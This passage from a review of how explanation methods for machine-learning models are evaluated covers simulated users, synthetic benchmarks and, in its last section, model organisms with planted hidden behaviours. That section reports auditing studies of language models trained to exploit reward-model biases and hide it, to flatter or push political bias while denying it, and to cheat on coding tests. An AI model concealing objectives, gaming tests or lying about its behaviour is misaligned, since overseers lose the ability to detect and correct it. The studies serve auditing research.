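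They compared these simulated users with groups of 20 online participants on two tasks. The first was to judge whether increasing a particular feature would increase a model's output. The second was to judge whether a model's training data contained a planted error, in which the ages of some high earners were replaced with the average value of 38.

| Task | Explanation | Accuracy of simulated user | Accuracy of people |
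|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of increasing a feature | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Error in the training data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The simulated users were much more accurate than people, but they correctly identified which explanation would help most. Chen and colleagues advise relying only on large differences between explanations, since small ones may not carry over to people. LIME did better on the first task and SHAP on the second. SHAP's poor result on the first task fits the experiments of Bilodeau and colleagues, in which SHAP was little better than guessing for deciding which way to move a feature.

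Chen and colleagues also report that SimEvals reproduced Hase and Bansal's finding that LIME helped most on census records. This is weaker support because the simulated users saw an explanation of the same case they had to predict, which can give away the answer. The results from human users also combine predictions about new inputs with predictions about edited ones.

*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) ran the fraud task with simulated users. SHAP and TreeInterpreter did better than LIME when the simulated user saw only the explanation, not the purchase details, possibly because LIME often listed the same feature, which wouldn't help separate fraudulent purchases from honest ones. LIME also had the worst revenue figure with the real analysts, though that difference wasn't significant.

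In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) use simulated users to find out which properties of an explanation suit a task. Their system, XAIsim2real, creates attributions that are as faithful as possible, or that give up some faithfulness to be shorter or to stay similar for similar inputs. The simulated user is a decision tree with a maximum depth of two, trained on only ten examples to approximate what a person could learn in one session.

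The researchers then tested 17 predicted differences between explanations on 156 people, who diagnosed imaginary aliens so that medical knowledge wouldn't help. Seven of the differences appeared in the full group and 13 among the better-performing half, and none was reversed. With about ten people per condition, the study could easily have missed real effects. The result for the better half is hard to interpret, because selecting people by their scores makes the scores within each condition more alike, which makes differences between conditions easier to detect.

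One of their tests separates faithfulness from generality. The model's output rose and fell in small waves around a long-term trend. The most faithful attribution gave the slope of the nearest wave, while a more stable one gave the trend. Simulated users predicted the effects of input changes better with the trend, although it was less accurate close to the original input. With human users, this advantage was significant only among the better-performing half.

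Simulated users like these leave out much of what makes explanations hard for people, including biases and the way information appears on a screen. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) try to fill part of this gap with a simulated user that has limited memory and chooses between reasoning strategies based on their likely accuracy and the time they take. It matched the decisions of 340 people better than standard machine learning models did, but the researchers calibrated it with data from those people, so it still needs testing on people and explanations it wasn't fitted to.

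Another problem is that a simulated user trained on explanations can learn to decode false ones. Suppose a method reverses the sign of every attribution, so that high debt appears to have helped the applicants it hurt. A simulated user would learn from the correct answers to reverse the signs again, and could then predict the model perfectly. But a loan officer who took the explanation at face value would expect more debt to improve an applicant's chances.

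## Synthetic benchmarks with a known right answer

In most of the tests so far, the correct explanation was unknown. In a synthetic benchmark, researchers construct the data, the model or both, so they know in advance what a correct explanation would be. For example, a researcher could invent 10,000 loan applicants, label everyone whose debt exceeds half their income "refuse", train a model on these labels, and check whether an explanation method names debt and income.

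### Data with known statistics

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduced XAI-BENCH, a set of synthetic tabular datasets. In the main experiments, the features follow a normal distribution in which every pair has the same correlation ρ, and a formula turns the features into a label. Because the researchers chose the distribution, they can calculate exactly how some features are distributed given the values of others. For example, if two features each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the second has the value 2, then the first has a mean of 2ρ and a variance of 1 − ρ². Observational Shapley values require averages like this for every combination of features, and real datasets rarely contain enough cases to estimate them all.

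The table shows results for a neural network trained on data with a ρ of 0.5. The first column of scores is the correlation between a method's attributions and the network's exact Shapley values. The second is the correlation between the attributions and the change in output when each feature is replaced on its own. Monotonicity measures whether the effects of adding features one at a time follow the method's ranking.

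| Method | Shapley values | Replacing one feature | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.930 | 0.799 | 0.550 |
| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.651 | 0.537 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.524 | 0.517 |
| MAPLE | 0.530 | 0.478 | 0.543 |
| breakDown | −0.127 | 0.110 | 0.562 |
| Random scores | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.525 |

SHAPR is a version of SHAP that accounts for correlated features. It was designed to estimate the quantity used as the right answer, so its lead in the first column is unsurprising. Liu and colleagues also provide interventional versions of their measures, which they recommend for questions such as why a model refused a loan. The method breakDown came last on Shapley values and first on monotonicity, but all the methods barely differ from random scores on monotonicity.

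Most methods did worse as the features became more correlated. On data with a linear formula, most scored above 0.9 in the single-feature test when ρ was 0, but LIME's score fell by as much as 90% when ρ reached 0.99. The test itself may cause part of this fall. When features are almost perfectly correlated, the others nearly determine the missing one, so replacing it with its expected value hardly changes the output, even if the model gives it a large weight.

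### Finding a shape in noise

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) hid shapes in small images and counted the shapes' pixels as the right answer for an explanation. Each shape is a T or an L made of four square blocks. In the simplest task, a network has to distinguish images with a T near the top left from images with an L near the bottom right. In a harder task, the shape can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations. Another task puts both shapes in every image, each lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match in this respect.

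If the shapes cover k pixels, an explanation's precision is the share of its k highest-scoring pixels that lie inside them. A second measure gives partial credit for near misses, based on how far the importance scores would have to move across the image to match the shapes.

The background is independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. In smoothed noise, nearby pixels have similar values, so a background pixel reveals some of the noise that covers the shape next to it. A network can use that pixel to cancel the noise, which makes it a suppressor variable. Clark and colleagues count any importance an explanation gives to it as an error. They tested sixteen explanation methods, which in most cases performed worse with smoothed noise than with independent noise.

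Clark and colleagues also included a Laplace filter, a simple edge detector, as a control. When the noise was smoothed, the filter beat nearly every explanation method on the tasks with moving shapes and with two shapes, although the convolutional networks classified these images with 100% accuracy. The researchers treat this as evidence against the explanation methods. It also shows a weakness in the score, because the filter would produce the same map for any network, including one with random weights. A high score therefore shows that a map marks the shape, but not that it describes the network.

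### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth) introduces 50 imaginary bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. A computer draws the birds and can leave out any part without leaving a grey hole in the image. The network's 50,000 training images include some incomplete birds, for which every species with the remaining parts counts as a correct answer. This makes incomplete birds familiar to the network, which solves the out-of-distribution problem that affects most removal tests.

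They score three properties of each explanation. For correctness, they remove one part at a time and check whether the network's score falls most for the parts that the explanation ranks highest. Completeness combines several checks, such as whether the parts named as important are enough for the network to give the same answer. For contrastivity, they ask for explanations of two other species that each share two parts with the bird, and check whether each explanation highlights the two parts that its species shares.

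Across 24 combinations of network and method, correctness was a particular weakness. Methods usually found the parts that mattered but couldn't reliably rank them by importance. Integrated gradients did best on average among the methods that work on any network, but the ranking of methods varied by network type.

The benchmark exposed a more basic fault in ProtoPNet, a network that explains its decisions by matching a patch of the new image with a similar patch from a training image. The two patches shared a bird part in only 510 of 1,000 matches, and 26.3% of the patches in the new images contained no part of the bird.

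Removing one part at a time assumes that the network processes the parts separately, which Hesse and colleagues acknowledge may be untrue. If the beak and the tail are each enough to identify the species, removing only one may have little effect, as with the two credit bureaus' records.

### When the model takes another route

A trained network can be highly accurate without using the features its designers had in mind. In the simplest task in *XAI-TRIS*, the absence of a T at the top left is as informative as the presence of an L at the bottom right. A network could therefore solve the task using only the top left. A faithful explanation of that network would leave out the L, but Clark and colleagues count the pixels of both shapes as important. They concede that a model may use only some of these pixels and that this "must be considered equally correct". Their measures penalise omissions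 less than false alarms, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained convolutional networks to recognise objects pasted onto textured backgrounds. When every object appeared equally often on every background, three attribution methods placed 94% to 96% of the importance on the object. When certain objects usually appeared on certain backgrounds, the share fell to between 50% and 53%. Lee and colleagues attribute the fall to the networks having learned to rely on the background. A test that counts only the object as correct would score the methods much lower on the second set of networks, even though they may have described both sets accurately.

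The objection applies to right answers that researchers derive from the data alone. It is much weaker against the Shapley values in XAI-BENCH or the removal of bird parts, because both measure what the trained network does. Researchers who use these measures must still choose what an attribution means, but they don't have to assume that the network learned the intended rule.

### Networks built by hand

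Another solution is to set the network's weights by hand, so that its computation is known as well as its data. XAI-Units does this for a series of small networks, each built to show one kind of behaviour, much as software engineers write a separate test for each function of a program. In one network, one feature cancels the effect of another, as when a normal temperature stops being reassuring because the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever. Another network computes whether at least one of its inputs is true.

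Lee and colleagues derive the correct attributions by setting inputs to a baseline, usually zero. The table shows the average squared error for five methods on the hand-built networks and on networks trained to do the same tasks.

| Method | Cancelling features, hand-built | Cancelling features, trained | OR rule, hand-built | OR rule, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.010 | 0.034 |
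| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.034 |
| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.108 | 3.287 | 0.066 |
| LIME | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.064 | 0.063 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.352 | 0.180 |

KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling both estimate Shapley values, so the large gap between them probably comes from how accurately they do so rather than from the values themselves. A benchmark that tested only KernelSHAP could have made Shapley values look worse than they are.

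Hand-built networks can reveal a real weakness in gradient methods but greatly exaggerate how much it would matter in practice. In the network with cancelling features, the cancellation switches off a hidden unit, and the gradient through that unit becomes zero. The temperature and the drug then both get an attribution of zero, as though neither had mattered. Lee and colleagues think trained networks are less affected because they spread the cancellation over many units. On the OR rule, the error for gradient times input was about 50 times as large on the hand-built network as on the trained one.

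That exaggeration can also reveal faults that would go unnoticed in tests on trained networks alone. In one test, some inputs can't affect the network's class probabilities, so a good method should give them no importance. DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 on the hand-built network and only 0.002 on the trained ones. Lee and colleagues traced the large error to Captum, a popular software library, which applied one of DeepLIFT's steps in the wrong place. Applying the step correctly reduced the error to zero.

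### Known circuits in transformers

Researchers who look for circuits need larger networks with known internal structure. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The program might calculate what fraction of the letters so far are x. Researchers then know exactly which components carry out each step. *Tracr* acknowledges that compiled models are less realistic than trained ones and that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

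Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of the weights and activations in a compiled transformer are zero. A search method that works on such a network may depend on those zeros. The team therefore trained 86 transformers, more natural than compiled ones, to contain known circuits. Of these circuits, 85 came from compiled programs and one was a simplified version of the circuit for completing the sentence about Mary and John.

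Their training method uses interchange interventions and rewards three things:

1. The network gives the right answer when nobody intervenes.
2. Swapping the activation of a component in the circuit changes the output exactly as the same swap would in the compiled model.
3. Swapping the activation of a component outside the circuit leaves the output unchanged.

The third requirement is new. Without it, a network can meet the first two even when components outside the intended circuit help compute its output. Gupta and colleagues found such components in networks trained the older way. They trained their 16 main models until each met the second and third requirements on every validation example.

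The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinarily trained network. In all 11 tasks checked, a circuit search on these models also behaved more like a search on ordinary models than a search on compiled models did.

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 models to compare five methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by removing them one at a time, clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison on circuits that people had worked out by hand had left it unclear which of the two was better. Edge attribution patching, which saves compute by using gradients to estimate the effect of each removal, did poorly in its basic form but nearly matched ACDC when combined with integrated gradients.

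These circuits are still simpler than natural ones. Each model performs one task and has few features to represent. The training also discourages backup components like those in GPT-2 small, because a backup that restored the original answer after a swap would violate the second requirement. A search method that misses backups would therefore lose little on this benchmark, though it could miss an important part of a natural circuit.

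### Restaurant reviews rewritten by people

Benchmarks for text usually control the causes in the input and measure their effects on a trained model, because nobody can compile a network that understands a restaurant review. Abraham and colleagues built CEBaB from 2,299 real reviews, which they paid people to rewrite so that only one aspect (food, service, noise or ambiance) changed. With the edits, the collection has 15,089 texts. The right answer is the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE), the change in the model's own output when a review is edited, so it applies whether or not the model rates reviews in the intended way.

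Most of the explanation methods tested did not beat a simple form of matching. Suppose a review praises the food and the decor, and we want to estimate how the model's output would change if the review criticised the food instead. Matching finds another real review that criticises the food and praises the decor, then subtracts the model's output for the first review from its output for the second.

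### A change that spreads

Toker and colleagues argue that human edits only approximate a true counterfactual, since nobody knows what the original reviewer would have written instead. For their benchmark, LIBERTy, they specify a causal model and have OpenAI's GPT-4o write texts from it. The three datasets contain posts describing symptoms, personal statements by job applicants, and interviews with nurses that a model uses to predict exposure to workplace violence.

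One of the interviews is with James, a 43-year-old African American nurse in a psychiatric department. The causal model chose his department with this equation:

department = round(0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise)

Gender is 0 for women and 1 for men, and race is 0 for African American nurses. A result of 1 means intensive care and 2 means psychiatric. If James's noise value was 0.8, for example, the sum was 1.7, which rounds to 2. The counterfactual in which James is a woman takes five steps:

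1. Keep the noise values from the original case, along with the interview's outline and the personal details that GPT-4o received.
2. Set gender to 0.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on gender. The sum for department is now 1.2, so the nurse works in intensive care. Gender also affects the type of licence and seniority, but here the effect is too small to change either.
4. Have GPT-4o write the interview again from the new values, always choosing its most probable next word so that chance plays no part.
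5. Run the model being explained on both interviews. The difference between its outputs is the ICaCE.

In both interviews, the nurse has worked for ten years and started learning Spanish after turning 40. But James says he first trained for a higher licence and then found his calling in his current role, while the woman says she chose the lower licence to start work quickly, a difference the causal model did not call for. Toker and colleagues count GPT-4o as part of the process that generates the data, which makes the counterfactual exact by definition, but some of the measured effect may still come from such incidental differences.

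Thirteen annotators checked samples of the texts and found that 94.2% of the intended concept values were stated or could be inferred. For job applications, the figure was 84.7%.

### Why matching came out ahead

The table gives the average results for five of the methods. Error is the distance between the reported and measured effects. Order is how well a method ranks pairs of changes, where 1 is perfect.

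| Method | Error | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a text model trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general similarity of meaning | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept from the activations (symptom posts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Gat and colleagues had found that counterfactuals written by a language model did best on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to how each benchmark produces its right answers. In CEBaB, people make small edits to a short text, and a language model can easily imitate these edits. In LIBERTy, a change spreads according to equations that the language model has never seen, so it has no basis for predicting, for example, that a male psychiatric nurse in this invented world would have worked in intensive care if he had been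 a woman. Matching avoids this difficulty because it searches 500 texts that the same equations produced.

The generated counterfactuals estimated total effects using the wrong assumptions about how the concepts influence one another. An auditor who wanted the direct effect of gender would not need those assumptions, so the result doesn't show that generated counterfactuals are generally unfaithful.

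The best matching method also had an advantage with some of the models. It measures similarity with DeBERTa, a text model, trained on the benchmark's task, and one of the five models to be explained was also DeBERTa trained on that task. The method's error was only 0.16 for that model. For GPT-4o, its error was 0.48, compared with 0.52 for matching on predicted concepts, so its lead was much smaller.

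Even the best method could miss the effect an auditor most wants to know about. When GPT-4o screened job applications, the three concepts with the largest effects were work experience, education and race. The best matching method's top three included age instead of race, and the top three from generated counterfactuals included socioeconomic status instead.

### GPT-4o and demographic concepts

The same counterfactuals show how strongly each model responds to a concept. The scores below add up the changes in the probabilities of all possible answers. The last column gives the effect on the real outcome in the causal model.

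| Task | Concept changed | GPT-4o | DeBERTa, trained on the task | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Gender | 0.594 | 1.192 | 1.271 |
| | Age | 0.300 | 0.758 | 1.154 |
| | Race | 0.724 | 0.350 | 0.484 |
| | Department | 1.203 | 0.595 | 1.232 |
| Job applications | Gender | 0.208 | 0.432 | 0.369 |
| | Age | 0.355 | 0.613 | 0.913 |
| | Race | 0.417 | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| | Certificates | 0.227 | 0.732 | 0.599 |

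In both tasks, GPT-4o's responses to gender and age are smaller than the true effects. Toker and colleagues conclude that proprietary models are much less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because their developers trained them to be, but GPT-4o is the only proprietary model in the study. It also responds weakly to certificates, which no developer would have trained it to ignore. A simpler explanation for some of the gap is that GPT-4o was never given the training data, so it could not learn the data's invented rules.

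Race is an exception, because GPT-4o's response to it in the interviews was larger than the true effect. Much of this response may be indirect, since race influences department in the causal model and GPT-4o responds strongly to department.

### What a benchmark score supports

One clear failure is enough to refute a general claim. For example, the hand-built OR network refutes the claim that multiplying the gradient by the input shows how much each feature contributed to the output of any network, however well the method does elsewhere. But the method itself must have caused the failure. DeepLIFT's error of 62.9 came from a software fault, and a network that relies on the background can make an accurate method look bad. A method can also seem to fail because the benchmark's right answer is for a different quantity, such as observational Shapley values when the method estimates interventional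 ones.

Success supports a much narrower conclusion, because a method's score can change sharply with the conditions. In XAI-BENCH's single-feature test, MAPLE scored 0.478 for the neural network in the first table, but only 0.034 for a decision tree trained on simulated wine data. On the same wine data, SHAPR came closest to the true Shapley values, with a correlation of 0.945, but scored lowest of all on a version of ROAR, at 0.549 compared with 0.698 for random scores.

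Liu and colleagues suggest making the test conditions resemble the intended use. For the wine data, they measured how 11 features of real wines vary together, drew artificial wines from a normal distribution with the same correlations, and rated them with a model based on the real ratings. A bank could do the same with its loan applications and test explanation methods on the artificial data before using them. But a normal distribution reproduces only averages, spreads and correlations between pairs of features, so it could generate applicants with a negative number of years in their job. It would probably also lose any unusual pattern that affects only a small group of customers, and the bank may most need its explanations to be right for those patterns.

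## Models trained to have a known hidden behaviour

Researchers can also get a known answer by training a particular behaviour into a realistic model instead of building a small network by hand. They then give an explanation tool to an investigator who doesn't know what the behaviour is. If investigators find the behaviour more often with the tool than without it, the tool has probably revealed something true about the model. Such a model is called a model organism, after the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people. A bank could test its auditors this way by training a copy of its lending model to refuse applicants from one district and seeing whether the auditors notice.

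Researchers know which hidden behaviour they trained into the model, but not which components produce it. They can therefore test whether a tool identifies the right behaviour, but the test provides little evidence about whether the tool describes the mechanism correctly.

### Shortcuts and triggers in image classifiers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, pasted every bird in a set of training photographs onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting classifier was 97% accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. They compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with a mask that marked only the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 for visual similarity, where 1 means identical, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored below 0.08. All 15 scored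 at least 0.78 against a second mask, but that mask weighted the background by the same method's attribution map of the background without an animal, so the score partly measures each method's agreement with itself.

In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers for dog-breed classifiers. They saw attribution maps and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier for sale. The median rating for a classifier that relied on backgrounds was 2 or 3, depending on the type of map, compared with 3 or 4 for a normal one. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the image, yet some still recommended the faulty classifier.

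These participants saw images that contained the shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) instead studied what happens when nobody knows what to look for. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class. To confirm that a model relied on the shortcut, they added it to images of other classes and required the prediction to switch more than 85% of the time. They then had 200 people rate dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale, after warning some of them about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings for the faulty classifiers.

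| What participants saw | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores for concepts | 3 | 2 |

Participants rejected the faulty classifier only when they had both a warning and TCAV, which scores concepts that the user chooses in advance. Without a warning, explanations made them less enthusiastic about the classifier but didn't lead them to reject it. The attribution maps also produced false alarms. When a hand X-ray contained the tag, maps for a normal model that ignored the tag still resembled a mask of the tag alone, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61.

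*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) uses triggers, which are features that change a classifier's answer when they appear in an image. One trigger, a patch showing a strawberry, made a classifier label red wolves as geese 92% of the time. Other triggers are ordinary objects that happen to be in the photograph. Finding a trigger is like finding a real fault that only unusual inputs expose, except that the researchers already know what the trigger is. This test is harder than the one with bird and dog backgrounds, because an investigator who explains only ordinary images never sees the trigger.

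### Auditing games with language models

In 2025, Marks and colleagues applied the design to language models in an auditing game. According to Anthropic, four human teams investigated a model trained to exploit biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal that it did so. Three teams found the hidden objective, using techniques that included sparse autoencoders. But a team can play the game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. With four teams and several techniques in use at once, nobody could tell from the results how much each technique had contributed.

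In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent that can repeat the audit as often as needed. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. They then trained every model, either mildly or strongly, not to admit its behaviour when asked.

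The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. A common fault such as flattery is easy to guess in ten tries, so the important comparison is with runs where the investigator could only chat. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

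| Additional tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Raw text for the target to continue, with a second model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the target's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of these three methods without help | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
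| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools did not use the model's internals. Tools that read or change activations helped only with the models that had learned their hidden behaviour from documents and had the milder further training. On those models, five such tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On the other models, they made little difference or slightly worsened the results. The type of training mattered about as much as the tool. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest.

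An investigator can also fail to use accurate evidence from a tool. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the investigating agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. For a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the same tool raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16. Steering towards honesty misled the agent by making models report faults they didn't have, which the agent then pursued. As with user studies, the score therefore depends on the investigator's skill as well as the truth of the explanation.

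### Traces of narrow training

Success on a planted behaviour may not carry over to behaviours that nobody planted. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found one reason to doubt that it does. They studied 33 models whose fine-tuning covered a single narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text, and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

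δ = E[h(fine-tuned) − h(original)]

δ was related to the subject of the training even though the text was not. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words obtained from δ were relevant to that subject. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cake model began writing about a method for baking cakes if a multiple of δ was added to its activations.

Minder and colleagues then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models after at most five exchanges with each. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

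They suspect the traces are a form of overfitting. Every training example concerns the same subject, so a model can improve its predictions by representing that subject all the time. When they replaced the part of the activations along δ with its value in the original model, predictions of the training text worsened in all three models they tested, while predictions of ordinary text improved in two. Mixing unrelated text into the training data greatly reduced the traces, though in some cases the model also learned the false facts less well. Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

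A tool could therefore do well in an auditing game by detecting these traces, but fail to detect a behaviour that emerged from broad training. It would still help an auditor who suspects that someone has fine-tuned a model for a narrow purpose.

### The Model Organism Lottery

If the traces come from how researchers plant a behaviour, planting the same behaviour differently should change how easily tools find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this with 61 models built from two small language models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. They chose three harmless behaviours: repeating false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turns to military matters.

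They used seven training methods. Six add the behaviour to a finished model by training it on example conversations, documents that imply the behaviour, or pairs of replies in which the preferred one shows it. Each of these three kinds of data is used both with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh method, meant to be more realistic, repeats a stage of OLMo's original training that also uses pairs of replies, with less than 2.5% of the data changed to show the behaviour.

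A strong behaviour is easier to find than a weak one, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the amount of training until the models in each family showed the behaviour about equally often. They then applied four tools, each of which compared a model's activations with those of an earlier version without the behaviour:

- An activation oracle, which describes activations in words.
- Steering with the average difference in activations, as in Minder and colleagues' study.
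- The logit lens, which converts activations into probabilities for words.
- The Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers.

The table shows the submarine family built from OLMo. The last column is the total probability that the logit lens assigned to words related to the behaviour at the last layer.

| Training | Military replies that mention submarines | Logit lens |
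|---|---|---|
| Built into the original training | 80.5% | 0.034 |
| Pairs of replies, mixed with unrelated data | 77.5% | 0.095 |
| Pairs of replies | 74.9% | 0.208 |
| Conversations, mixed with unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.162 |
| Conversations | 75.2% | 0.687 |

The model that learned the behaviour during its original training mentioned submarines most often, but its score was only about a twentieth of the highest score. Szablewski and colleagues excluded the two models trained on documents because an investigator could too often identify their behaviour from ordinary replies.

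With activation oracles and steering, the more realistic training method gave the lowest or second-lowest score in almost every family. The other training methods had no consistent order. The logit lens was an exception for Italian food, where the more realistic model was the easiest to read. Adding unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it lowered accuracy substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and made little difference in four. This conflicts with Minder and colleagues' finding, possibly because they didn't hold the strength of the behaviour constant when they added unrelated text.

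Szablewski and colleagues also used distillation, training 96 "student" models on replies written by models that already had a behaviour. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 16.3% of the time in students of the trained models, compared with 41.1% in the trained models themselves. This may be because the students never saw the artificial training data. They learned only from another model's ordinary replies, which may lack the unnatural style that makes the behaviour easier to identify in the trained models.

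Chance differences between training runs probably don't explain the results. When the researchers retrained the OLMo cake models with the data in two other orders, the scores barely changed. But the tools already did poorly on that family, so the scores had less room to vary.

### Whether these benchmarks overstate the tools

These results support the argument that planted behaviours make explanation tools look better than they are. Most benchmarks plant the behaviour by training a finished model on narrow data, which leaves traces that broad training doesn't. *Your model organisms might be fried* adds that planting a behaviour may damage a model in unrelated ways, which would make it less like the models people use. Karvonen and colleagues found that three kinds of tool that had helped in auditing games did not help with natural behaviours, although their observers had to predict the effects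 of edits instead of discovering a behaviour.

Comparing a model with an earlier version also makes the task easier. In the submarine family, the logit lens never scored above 0.00002 in the last layer when applied to the finished model alone.

However, a faithful tool could still score low in the Lottery study, because the researchers mostly looked for the behaviour on prompts unrelated to it. If a model brings up submarines only when someone mentions war, a faithful explanation of how it writes a bedtime story need not include submarines. A tool can succeed on such prompts only if the training also affected how the model handles unrelated text, so the scores partly measure this side effect. A side experiment with sparse autoencoders on the Gemma models is consistent with this. All five submarine models scored above the level expected from noise on military prompts that didn't mention submarines,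 but only one did on general prompts, and only just. An auditor would have to suspect the topic already to choose the military prompts.

The models were also small and the behaviours harmless, so the results may differ for large models with dangerous behaviours. In their online summary of *The Model Organism Lottery*, the researchers acknowledge that two models matched on how often they show a behaviour may still behave differently in other respects. Even their more realistic method changes only one stage of training, and they don't regard it as fully realistic.

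Planted behaviours provide a known answer in a working language model, which is rare in this field, and none of these studies recommends abandoning them. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models made in many ways, matching the strength of the behaviour across models, and not drawing conclusions from any single model. Sheshadri and colleagues varied the training in *AuditBench* but didn't match the strength of the behaviour, so some of the gap between their easiest and hardest models may exist because some models showed their behaviour more often.

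Varying the training and matching the behaviour would make the comparison between tools fairer. But the best results depended on having an earlier version of the model, which these changes would not provide. Many of the most advanced models have no natural version to compare against that differs only in the behaviour an auditor is looking for.
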